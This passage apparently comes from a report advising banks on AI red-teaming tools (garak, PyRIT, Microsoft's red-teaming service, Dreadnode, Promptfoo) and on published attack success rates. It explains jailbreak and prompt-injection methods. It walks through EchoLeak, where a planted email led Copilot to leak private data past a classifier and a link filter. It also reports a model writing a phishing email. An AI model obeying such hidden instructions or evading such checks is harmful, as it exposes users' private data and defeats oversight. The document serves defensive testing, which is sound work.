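| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Hidden instructions in content | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Replay of leaked text | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The detector for misleading claims was only 2% accurate, far worse than guessing, so its definition of success was probably nearly the opposite of GPT-5.2's. The fixed rules did better than Grok 4.1 on leaked text, perhaps because a program can check whether the reply contains it. Replacing all the detectors added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Accuracy was slightly higher when Erez and colleagues replaced only 17 of them, so a bank could keep the fixed rules where they work well.

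Language models differ as judges too, partly because of the instructions they get. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on 400 human-labelled replies, then on a harder set of 330 that excluded plain refusals. The best method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its false-positive rates on the two sets were 5.8% and 3.9%, so the 5% in the example above is realistic even for a good judge. Another method, JailbreakBench, gives a single verdict on the whole reply. It was 85.5% accurate on the harder set, but about 35% of the successes it reported were false.

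JADES may have had an advantage on the first set of replies, because its developers also created that set. It also came first on the other set, which makes the result more convincing. All the replies were in English.

Misses can be just as common. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automated judges against 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, ranging from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. False positives were rarer, under 3% in every subject except chemical threats (7.6%). Because error rates vary this much, a bank can't safely use one correction for every kind of attack. It should label enough replies to estimate the judge's errors separately for each category that could trigger closer monitoring, and for each language its customers use.

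## Microsoft's PyRIT and the testing of its own products

garak comes with its attacks ready to run, which suits a bank that wants to check for known weaknesses. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products, needed to explore systems that nobody had attacked before. It built PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Toolkit), a set of parts from which testers assemble their own attacks.

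### From scripts to a toolkit

PyRIT began as a collection of one-off scripts. Microsoft released it as free software in February 2024, and its red team had used it in more than 100 operations by that October, as Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues report in *PyRIT* (2024).

Suppose testers want to know whether a false invoice can make the bank's assistant divert a payment. In PyRIT, a dataset supplies the basic attack texts, and converters change them, for example by translating them, encoding them or turning them into images. A target then sends the result to the system. The target is usually a model's programming interface, but testers can also write one that sends an email or edits a web page for the model to read later. The invoice attack needs a similar target.

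A scorer, PyRIT's name for a judge, determines whether the attack worked. Testers could write a scorer that checks the payment service's records instead of the assistant's reply. Memory stores each message before and after conversion, so staff can see what the testers meant to ask and what the assistant received. An orchestrator runs the parts together.

The simplest orchestrators send a list of prompts and score the replies. In a multi-turn attack, the orchestrator gives a language model an objective. The model generates a message, receives the reply and the scorer's verdict, and then generates another message. Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The attacking model, GPT-4o, obtained the passwords for the first four of ten levels. The researchers do not report how many attempts this took, so the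 demonstration can't be used to estimate how often the method works.

Their scorer was also lenient. In one conversation, it recorded a success when the chatbot listed the password's letters, although the list left out a repeated letter and a player would still have had to work out the word. A scorer that entered the answer into the game would have been stricter.

A bank that runs the same version of garak twice sends much the same attacks both times, so it can compare the results. With PyRIT, an attacking model may write different messages in every run, and testers change the prompts, converters and scorer as they learn. PyRIT is therefore better for finding new failures but worse for tracking an attack success rate, unless testers keep those parts fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* credits it with strong multi-turn attacks, scoring and logging,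 but finds it weaker at tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long tasks.

### A service in Microsoft's cloud

In April, Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent, a service on the cloud platform it now calls Microsoft Foundry. The service supplies the attack prompts, a language model trained to simulate attackers, and the judges. In November, Microsoft (2025) extended the service from models to agents, and Microsoft's blog post *Foundry Control Plane* (slbird, 2025) announced that it was generally available.

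According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, companies can scan a system when they choose a model, when they change it, before release, and on a schedule after release. Developers can run small scans on their own computers, but scheduled scans and tests of agents' actions need the cloud version. Through Microsoft's programming interface, they can also start a scan from their release process, much as Red Hat's users do with garak.

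To test for forbidden actions, the service drafts a policy based on the agent's tools. It sorts actions into those the agent must never take, high-risk ones that need a person's approval, and irreversible ones that need disclosure and confirmation. After the bank reviews and edits the policy, the service writes attacks designed to make the agent break it. A violation counts as a successful attack, so the attack success rate depends on the policy. If the bank forgot to require approval for payments to new accounts, the test would not count an unapproved payment to one as a failure.

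The service also tests for prompt injection in documents and emails. It gives the agent a harmless request, plants an attack in the output of a simulated tool, and checks what the agent does next. This test resembles the false invoice case, but the bank's assistant would probably reach the payment service through a function the bank wrote itself, and Microsoft lists function calls as unsupported. The service also excludes agents hosted outside Foundry, browser automation and tools that operate a computer.

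Other limits affect what a good score means:

- The tests for forbidden actions and data leaks work only in English and in a single turn, according to Microsoft's overview. However, the sample code for forbidden actions in Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* asks for five turns, so a bank should check how many its own scans use.
- The data leak test searches for recognisable formats. It could catch an account number but miss a paraphrase of a customer's financial troubles.
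- The simulated tools return invented data, but they cannot imitate the effects of an action such as a payment.
- The judges are language models and can produce false positives, so Microsoft recommends that people review the results before acting on them.

Cloud scans also hide the harmful prompts from the results. This protects staff from disturbing text but makes it harder for a validator to check the judge or repeat an attack by hand.

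### What the scorecard reports

The scorecard gives the attack success rate overall, for each category of harm, for each level of attack complexity, and for each combination of category and technique. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, a 2025 guide to the local version, describes complexity as the effort an attacker needs. Encoding a request counts as easy, rewriting it with another language model counts as moderate, and combining the two can count as difficult. Below the summary, the scorecard lists each attack and reply with the judge's verdict and reason. Reviewers can mark each verdict with a thumbs up or down, according to Microsoft's *Viewing AI red teaming results in Azure AI Foundry project (preview)*.

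By default, the local version writes ten prompts for each of four categories: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. It sends these 40 prompts unchanged, then applies each chosen technique to all of them. Each score for one category and technique therefore comes from only ten attempts, too few for 0% to be reassuring.

The overall rate also depends on how many ineffective techniques the bank includes. Suppose the assistant refuses all 40 plain prompts, but one technique works on 12 of them, a success rate of 30%. If the bank runs Microsoft's five default techniques and the other four fail, the scan has 240 attempts, including the plain prompts, and the overall rate is 5%. If it runs all 21 techniques in the 2025 guide and the other 20 fail, the overall rate is 1.4%. A bank that uses the score as a trigger should therefore keep the techniques fixed or set the trigger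 on the technique with the highest success rate.

A low attack success rate may also reflect a filter more than the model behind it. In a worked example, Microsoft scanned the same application running on each of three older models. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 2% with Llama 3.1 and 12.5% with Hermes 3. GPT-4o mini ran behind the cloud platform's content filter, which blocked many of the attacks, while the other two ran locally. The comparison is useful for choosing between those set-ups, but it does not separate the effect of the model from that of the filter.

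### Alerts and live monitoring

Microsoft links attack tests to live monitoring more closely than Red Hat does. Its platform can show the results of scheduled scans alongside an agent's response times, error rates and evaluation scores, according to Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard*. Staff can set an alert for red team findings. The platform also sends scan results to Azure Monitor, Microsoft's general monitoring service, where staff can compare them with signals from other software.

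However, scheduled scans and alerts in the dashboard are still in preview. Microsoft offers no service guarantee for previews and recommends against using them in production, which is a serious limit for a feature meant to monitor production systems.

A bank should also check who receives the alerts. Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet* lists policy, security and evaluation alerts in the view that covers all of a company's agents, but does not mention scan findings. The bank could schedule a scan that is sure to fail and see whether the right people hear about it.

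Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* advises security teams to compare each scan with earlier ones and keep adding new attacks. If an agent fails new scenarios after a model update, the team should treat the failure as a security regression that needs immediate attention. But adding attacks makes the overall rates harder to compare between scans. The bank could keep one fixed set of attacks to follow the trend and a second, changing set to look for new weaknesses.

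Staff get an alert about a bad result, but Microsoft describes no setting that automatically increases monitoring in response. The bank would have to write that rule itself. The rule could, for example, change the platform's continuous evaluation, in which judges score a sample of the agent's live replies. The default limit is 100 evaluations an hour, so if the assistant gives 2,000 replies an hour, the judges score at most 5% of them. Assuming random sampling, if ten attacks succeeded in an hour, there would be about a 40% chance that the judges scored at least one of those replies. Raising the limit to 1,000 after a bad scan would increase that chance to over 99%, although the judges would still have to recognise the attack.

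A scan is also a poor test of whether the bank's logs would show an attack. When the service tests an agent's actions, it uses a temporary run so that the platform doesn't log the harmful data or store the conversations. The bank would need a separate test, with normal logging on, to find out what its security staff would see.

### Lessons from 100 products

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published its lessons from attacking 100 generative AI products. The team describes each operation by the system, the person who causes the failure, the methods, the weakness and the impact. It plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, such as someone in distress who gets a harmful reply from a chatbot.

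The team scopes an operation by working backwards from a possible harm to the attacks that could cause it. As in Singapore's pilot, the harm depends on the product as well as the model. The team also considers what the model can do. A small model that cannot decode an encoded request will not follow it, so testers can spend their time on other tests.

The team rarely needed to calculate an attack from a model's parameters, because a hand-written prompt or an image with text on it could be enough. Some weaknesses had nothing to do with language models. In one video application, an outdated component allowed an uploaded file to reach internal systems. Security testers would recognise this flaw from ordinary software, but a scanner that only sends prompts to a model would have missed it.

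Automation helped the team try more prompts, vary them and repeat them. In the clearest example, Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe a six-week operation for the release of Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models. Testers prepared hundreds of prompts and prompt-image pairs across 15 categories of harm, and PyRIT converted, sent and scored them. For the text model, the testers imitated both an unskilled attacker, who asks directly, and a more capable one, who uses encodings, translations and published jailbreaks. They still carried out some of the gradual, multi-turn attacks by hand.

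After each round, the developers retrained the models and the red team attacked them again. Harmful replies fell considerably in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues acknowledge that the published rates are higher than ordinary users would see, because the team wrote its prompts to produce harmful replies. The improvement may also look too large if the developers trained on the same prompts used in the retest. Lopez Munoz and colleagues do not describe a separate set of prompts held back for retesting.

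The red team relied on people for judgements that its tools could not make well. A language model might detect abusive language but fail to assess whether chemical instructions would work, whether a phrase is offensive in a particular culture, or how a frightened person would take a reply. There were also no existing tests for some failures. For example, to find out whether a model could help run telephone scams, testers connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and examined how the whole system behaved.

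For this reason, the team treats red teaming and benchmarking as different activities. Benchmarks measure known harms and allow comparisons between models or versions. Red teaming searches a particular product for harms that nobody has yet defined. Its findings can later become part of a benchmark.

The distinction also affects triggers for monitoring, although the team does not discuss them. An exploratory operation may find one serious failure but produce no meaningful failure rate, so a numerical limit would not work as a trigger. A bank could still monitor more closely after such a failure, but its rule would have to depend on the failure's severity.

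### The External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance on 27 July 2026. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) writes that the reason for the alliance is that Microsoft's own staff cannot supply every kind of expertise. Siva Kumar belongs to the company's AI Red Team and also worked on the 2020 interviews about machine learning security.

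Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university research groups on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red team operations. Some of the groups study attacks on AI, while others study how AI can help defenders. The gifts have no conditions, so Microsoft does not direct the research towards its products.

The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) reported a gift of the same size. If all 18 groups received as much, the total would be $450,000. That could pay for useful studies, but not for all of them to test Microsoft's products continuously. The specialist network is more relevant to product testing, though the announcement does not specify how many people will join, which products they will attack or whether they may publish their findings.

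### EchoLeak

By finding a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, outside researchers had already shown how much they could contribute. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats and passing relevant passages to a language model. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outside attacker could steal some of this information by sending an employee a single email. It named the flaw EchoLeak.

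The email contained hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email, the model could follow those instructions, take private information from its other sources and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser would then load the image automatically, which sent the information out. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

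*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past two of Microsoft's defences, a classifier designed to detect prompt injection and a filter that removed outside links. The final request also went through a Microsoft service that the browser's security rules trusted. The attacker had to get through every one of these steps for the attack to work.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (Information Security Buzz also dates the fix to May). The flaw became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that it had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in real attacks.

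For about four months, Microsoft knew of a serious weakness in Copilot that its customers did not know about. A bank using Copilot could not have decided to monitor it more closely in response. Earlier disclosure would have allowed this, but it would also have alerted attackers to the weakness. Only Microsoft could have increased monitoring without that risk, and it is unclear from the published accounts of EchoLeak whether it did.

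The table describes how the attack worked. Its last two columns are speculation about what testers could have done and what logs could have shown.

| What failed | What a pre-release test would have needed | What a log could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot searched an outsider's email together with private files | An attacker who could only send email | An outside email among the sources for an unrelated answer |
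| The classifier missed the hidden instructions | Repeated rewording in response to the classifier | The classifier's score for the email, even if it was too low to block it |
| The model followed the instructions | A fake secret planted in the employee's files | The file with the secret among the same answer's sources |
| The filter missed the link | Attempts to disguise the link in different ways | An answer containing an outside address |
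| The browser sent the information out | A real browser, and a server to record what arrived | An unusually long web request just after the answer |

Each signal would be common in ordinary work. Suppose a company's staff get 50,000 answers a day from Copilot, of which 20% draw on an outside email and 1% contain an outside link. If the two are unrelated, about 100 answers a day would have both. Security staff could narrow these down by looking for links that contain text from a private file. But an alert for requests to unfamiliar websites would probably have missed EchoLeak, because the request went through a trusted Microsoft service.

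Willison (2025) called EchoLeak a variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. The danger arises when a system can read private data, receives text from strangers and has a way to send information out. Copilot had all three, so a review of its design could have identified the risk before anyone wrote an attack. Aim Labs similarly said that an email from an untrusted sender should not be able to interact with privileged data, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

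Finding the complete attack would have been harder. Suppose each attempt had a 5% chance of passing the classifier, a 50% chance of making the model obey, a 2% chance of getting a link past the filter and a 10% chance of making the browser send the data. If these chances were independent, one attempt in 20,000 would succeed. Testers who ran 1,000 fixed attacks would find no successful attack about 95% of the time. If they instead attacked each step separately, with the other defences switched off, they would need about 82 attempts on average to beat every step once. They could then try to combine the methods that worked, although a method that beats one defence may be more likely to trigger another.

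Lopez Munoz and colleagues mention Copilots among the products Microsoft had tested with PyRIT but do not describe those tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the red team tried this kind of attack and failed, or never tried it. Microsoft's current cloud service would probably not have found the whole chain either. It can plant hidden instructions in a simulated email, but it judges the agent's replies and tool use, whereas the data left Copilot only when the employee's browser loaded the image.

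## The commercial platforms of Dreadnode and Promptfoo

Microsoft's red team interprets its own results, but a bank's risk team often gets results from somebody else and can't tell from a log of several thousand hostile prompts which weakness to repair first. Dreadnode, which sells attack testing, and Promptfoo, which makes an open-source testing tool, both turn such logs into reports. Both have agreed to be bought by larger companies that offer AI models or defences for AI, so a bank has to consider whether it can still rely on them as independent testers.

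### From an attack log to a finding

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, by three Dreadnode employees (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), describes the company's platform and a test they ran with it. A tester types an objective in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes the program that runs them and uploads the results. The agent can also apply over 450 "transforms", which change the form of a prompt much as PyRIT's converters do.

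One attack in the test aimed to make Llama 4 Scout, a Meta language model, write a phishing email. An attacking model drafted several versions of the request, a judge scored the replies, and the search continued from the most promising versions. The platform also translated the request into another language, because most safety training uses English. Llama 4 Scout then wrote a convincing email that impersonated a bank.

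The platform saves every prompt, reply and score in a record called a trace. It uses the trace to create a finding, a single entry that a reviewer can check and correct.

| Field | The phishing example | What a risk team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning full compliance | See how far the model went |
| Severity | Critical | Decide what to look at first |
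| Evidence | The most successful prompt and the email it produced | Check whether the judge was right |
| Attack details | The search method and the change of language | Repeat the attack after a repair |
| Catalogue tags | Codes from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST and Google | Group similar findings and file them as evidence |
| Trace link | The full exchange | Investigate how the attack developed |

Reviewers can reclassify a finding as a jailbreak, a partial success, a refusal or an error, and change its severity. They record their reasons, and the platform recalculates the totals. A bank would still have to add other details, such as the live applications that use the model, the person responsible for the repair and the date of the retest.

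### What the catalogue tags are for

OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications lists common security risks and ways to reduce them, so a developer can use an OWASP tag to look up possible fixes. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI. Security staff use its codes to compare a test result with real incidents or with another company's report. The NIST tags connect a finding to a task in the AI Risk Management Framework, which helps a risk team show an auditor what it has done.

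Dheekonda and colleagues list the same few tags for the findings in their test, including OWASP's code for prompt injection, ATLAS's codes for direct prompt injection and jailbreaks, and NIST's Measure 2.7. OWASP, like NIST, counts a user's own attempts as prompt injection. A manager who counted findings under OWASP's code would therefore combine phishing requests with invoices that contain hidden instructions, although the two need different defences.

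The platform assigns tags according to the attack's goal and method, so if the judge wrongly scores a refusal as a successful attack, the false finding gets the same tags as a real one. The tags also do not show compliance. Under Measure 2.7, a company should evaluate and document its system's security, and a test with hundreds of critical findings can support that task as well as a test with none.

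### The test of Llama Scout

Dheekonda and colleagues gave the agent 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It used three search methods and five prompt settings, one of which left the prompt unchanged. The agent ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 attempts in about three hours, and the researchers wrote no code.

They report an attack success rate of 85% (573 findings divided by 674 attacks). But the platform classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, with 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Subtracting the full and partial successes from the 573 findings leaves 152, exactly the number of low-severity findings. The reported rate therefore appears to include 152 refusals that the judge scored at 0.3 or higher. Without them, the rate would be 62.5%.

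Even the lower rates apply to a persistent attacker, since each attack took about 11 attempts on average. They also depend on a judge that nobody appears to have checked against human labels. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, a weakness also seen in Red Hat's default settings.

The results for individual techniques are harder to interpret. Two of the search methods succeeded 100% of the time and the third 96%, but no mix of those rates can average 85%. For those rates, a goal may have counted as achieved if any version of the attack worked. Trying all 68 goals with every method and setting would also have taken 1,020 attacks, so some techniques may have faced easier goals than others. The clearest result is the 80% success rate for unchanged prompts, by the paper's count, which means the search methods often worked without any disguise.

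Dheekonda and colleagues argue that their agent reduces weeks of work to hours. Their test shows that it can run many attacks quickly, but no experts did the same job by hand for comparison, and they acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. An earlier study they cite, which shares two authors with theirs, covered 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. This supports automation in general, although people who automate their attacks may also be more skilled.

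### A severity rule without the application

Dreadnode calculates a finding's severity from its score and the category of the attack's goal. A score of at least 0.9 makes a finding critical in nine of the 15 categories, including harmful content, leaked credentials and misuse of tools. In the other six, which include bias and general jailbreaks, the same score makes it high. If the score is at least 0.7 but below 0.9, the severity is one level lower. Below 0.7, the category has no effect, and a finding is medium if it scores at least 0.5, low if it scores at least 0.3, and informational otherwise.

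The rule doesn't depend on what the application can access or do. Suppose testers attack the bank's assistant and get the three results below. The scores are invented, but each is plausible for a judge that measures how fully the assistant carried out the attacker's goal.

| Result | Category | Score | Severity | Harm to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a phishing email but has no means of sending it | Harmful content | 1.0 | Critical | Small, because scammers can easily get such text elsewhere |
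| A customer makes the assistant look up opening hours that nobody needs | Tool misuse | 1.0 | Critical | Almost none |
| A false invoice asks for $10,000, and the assistant pays $6,000, the most it is allowed to | Tool misuse | 0.6 | Medium | $6,000 for each invoice |

The score measures how close the attacker came to the original goal, but the bank cares about what it lost. The payment gets a lower score because the attacker wanted more, so the bank would deal last with the only attack that cost it money.

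Some of the categories also describe attack methods instead of harms. "Multi-turn escalation" can be rated critical, while a general jailbreak can only be rated high. The same forbidden answer could therefore get a higher severity rating if the attacker needed a long conversation to get it, even though a weakness that takes one message is easier to exploit.

The rule is defensible because testers often attack a model before anyone has decided what to connect it to, as in the Llama Scout test, when they know little beyond the goal and the reply. A fixed rule also treats every model alike, and reviewers can override it. But once the bank has built an application, its reviewers should change the severity according to the worst action its permissions allow, whether another control would stop that action, and whether staff could reverse it.

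### Configuring Promptfoo for one application

Promptfoo lets teams set severity themselves. Its open-source tool reads a configuration file, writes attacks to match, sends them to the application and grades the replies. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes four main settings. The target is the system to attack, and the purpose describes what that system is for. Each plugin generates a particular kind of attack, and strategies change how the tool delivers the attacks, for example by wrapping a request in a jailbreak.

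For its assistant, the bank might choose plugins that test for hidden instructions in documents, access to another customer's data and commitments the assistant has no authority to make. It could also write its own policy, such as a ban on payments to new accounts without approval, and have the tool generate attacks that try to break it. The bank can describe different situations, such as a customer who has logged in and one who has not, and the tool tests and grades each separately. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* recommends describing the application in detail because this improves both the attacks and the grading.

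The bank can also give the judge instructions. In one of Promptfoo's examples, a financial assistant can discuss funds by name and fails only if it gives specific investment advice. Without such guidance, the judge might count ordinary customer service as a failure.

Each plugin has its own severity setting, so the bank could rate unauthorised payments critical and swearing low. This avoids the worst mistakes in the table above, because the bank knows what its assistant can do. However, every failure from a plugin starts with the same severity, so someone still has to distinguish a diverted payment of $5 from one of $50,000.

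In a release pipeline, a team can label each test with the code version it ran against, which helps validators trace a new failure to the change that caused it. The team can also choose which catalogues appear in the report, including OWASP's lists, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's measure function and the EU AI Act.

By default, the tool writes attacks only in English and generates only five tests per plugin. Even if five independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 45%. The bank should raise the number of tests for any plugin whose result could delay a release.

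### Keeping past failures as regression tests

A regression test checks that an old fault has not returned. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes a setting that adds attacks that previously worked against a target to the next test of that target. These attacks run first, so other strategies can build on them, for instance by translating them.

The limit on the number of tests applies to old and new attacks together. In Promptfoo's example, the tool writes five new attacks, combines them with attacks that succeeded earlier, removes duplicates and keeps the five most relevant. If 12 attacks had succeeded earlier, at least seven of them would be dropped. A bank should therefore set a higher limit or keep the serious ones in a separate set that it always runs in full.

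The tool identifies the target by a label, so a team that renames its assistant could lose the connection to its past failures. In 2025, the setting also used only the database on the tester's own computer. Many release pipelines start a fresh machine for every run, which would have no past failures to retry. A bank should check whether this limit still applies to its version, and use a known failure to confirm that its pipeline repeats old attacks.

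If an attack fails on one retest, that is weak evidence of a repair, because a model's answers vary. If an attack works 20% of the time and nobody has fixed the weakness, a single retest would miss it 80% of the time. The bank would have to run the attack 14 times to bring the chance of missing the weakness every time below 5%.

Old failures also distort the attack success rate. They make an unrepaired assistant look worse than a fresh sample of attacks would, and can overstate the improvement after a repair, as with Phi-3. The bank should report results for old and new attacks separately. It should also correct the judge's mistakes before the next test, as Promptfoo recommends, because otherwise the tool may keep retrying attacks that never worked.

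### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. The price was undisclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Investors had valued Promptfoo at $119 million after a $22 million funding round the year before, according to PitchBook data cited in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run agents.

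OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, went further in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, writing that the tool would remain open source, work with any AI model or application, and support many suppliers. Many companies depend on that promise, since 130,000 developers were using the tool each month by the founders' count.

Neither announcement commits OpenAI to adding new features to the open-source version or to maintaining it for a set period. Users can keep the code Promptfoo has already published, but a testing tool loses value if nobody adds new attacks.

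Customers can now get these tests from OpenAI in two ways. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service for enterprise customers and also recommends the open-source tool Promptfoo. Customers of the managed service may submit only assets that they own or have permission to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to analyse or report weaknesses in third-party code. A bank that wants to examine a supplier's software independently would find the open-source tool more useful.

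### Who should own the tests

Other testing companies have made similar deals. The network security company Zscaler (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that it had acquired SPLX, whose product runs more than 5,000 simulated attacks. CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance* reports that the companies did not disclose the terms. A year later, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would buy Dreadnode to add automated tests to its Falcon security platform. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $95 million, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026). CrowdStrike expects to complete the deal in the quarter that ends in January 2027.

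A model supplier that owns a testing tool has a reason to make its own models look secure. It could neglect attacks that work on them, or add attacks that mainly work on competitors' models. Promptfoo uses an OpenAI model to write attacks by default, so a bank testing an assistant built on OpenAI's models should use another supplier's model to write them. NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT already raise the same conflict of interest, because both companies sell AI products.

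A security vendor may have the opposite incentive. If it also sells guardrails, a long list of critical findings helps it sell them. Once a customer buys one, the vendor has a reason to run tests that the guardrail will pass. Even an honest vendor could end up running such tests, because if it designs and tests the guardrail with the same list of attacks, the tests won't include the attacks that the design missed.

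The owners argue that customers benefit from having testing and protection together. Zscaler says it can find a company's AI systems, test them with attacks and place guardrails around the risky ones, all "on one platform". Webster and D'Angelo expect OpenAI's resources and research to help them catch weaknesses earlier. CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike plans to use Dreadnode's findings to recommend security improvements through Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting agents. A separate testing company would find this harder because it would not control the live defences.

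These are advantages, and none of the announcements or reports describes an owner manipulating a test. The bank's own validators can also remain independent while using a supplier's tool, as long as they choose the attacks, inspect the judge and keep the full results. They have less control over a managed service that only gives them a score.

Validators can look for bias by planting the same ten weaknesses in two versions of the assistant, one built on the tool owner's model and the other on a competitor's. If the tool finds five in the first and nine in the second, that is only weak evidence of bias, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. With 40 weaknesses in each version, finding 20 and 36 would be strong evidence of a real difference. The validators would then have to repeat the test with a tool from another owner, because the competitor's model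 might make the weaknesses easier to find.

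## Attack rates published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Most companies buy an AI model instead of building one, so the supplier's attack test results are often their first evidence of how susceptible the model is to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic publish these results in system cards, the safety reports that come with their models. The cards can help a bank choose between models, but they are weaker evidence about the bank's own assistant. The reported success rates also depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

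### Results for recent models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers direct prompt injection, by the user, and indirect injection, through content such as the false invoice. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an AI model it had trained to write such attacks. Astra resisted 99.99% of the direct attacks and 99.79% of the indirect ones, up from 96.23% for the previous model.

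OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks saved from its public competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Across its scenarios, this chance averaged 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by versions 5.1 and 5.2. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a test from the Fable 5 card in which an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each coding scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the lowest rate yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

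| Model | Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct injection | GPT-Red | Average for a single query | Not specified | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | GPT-Red | Average for a single query | Not specified | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | Attacks saved from Gray Swan's competitions | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
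| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |

The best result in the table is the least useful to a bank worried about false invoices, because it covers only direct attacks, which come from the user. GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, indirect attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra.

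Astra's attack success rates of 0.21% and 8.5% are compatible because they were measured differently. GPT-Red's 0.21% is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan's 8.5% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. Gray Swan had also selected attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model.

The 0.41% for Fable 5 could be the share of scenarios in which the attacker ever succeeded, or the share of all attempts that succeeded. The first would be reassuring, but the second much less so, because an attacker who succeeds in 0.41% of independent attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 200. A bank should ask the supplier which of the two a published rate measures.

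Suppliers also retire their tests, which makes trends hard to follow. The security company NeuralTrust reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91% for resisting injection through function calls, which the bank's assistant would use to make payments. OpenAI dropped that test for Astra because recent models scored too well for it to be informative.

### How attempts and safeguards change the result

An older Anthropic system card shows how widely one model's results can vary. VentureBeat reported these figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In the computer use test, the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting.

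| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |

Anthropic could truthfully have advertised any of the four results. A bank that read only the coding result would have concluded that the model was immune, but it might have rejected the model for every purpose if it had read only the third row.

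The results for computer use also show why a bank can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one attempt. The model still resisted in about a fifth of the scenarios after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 25. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

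The safeguards may have helped less than the table suggests. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, so the test may have included only 14. If so, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate with safeguards runs from about 33% to 79%.

In another application, the same model resisted attacks much better. Willison describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. The assistant had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands on instructions in an email. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed.

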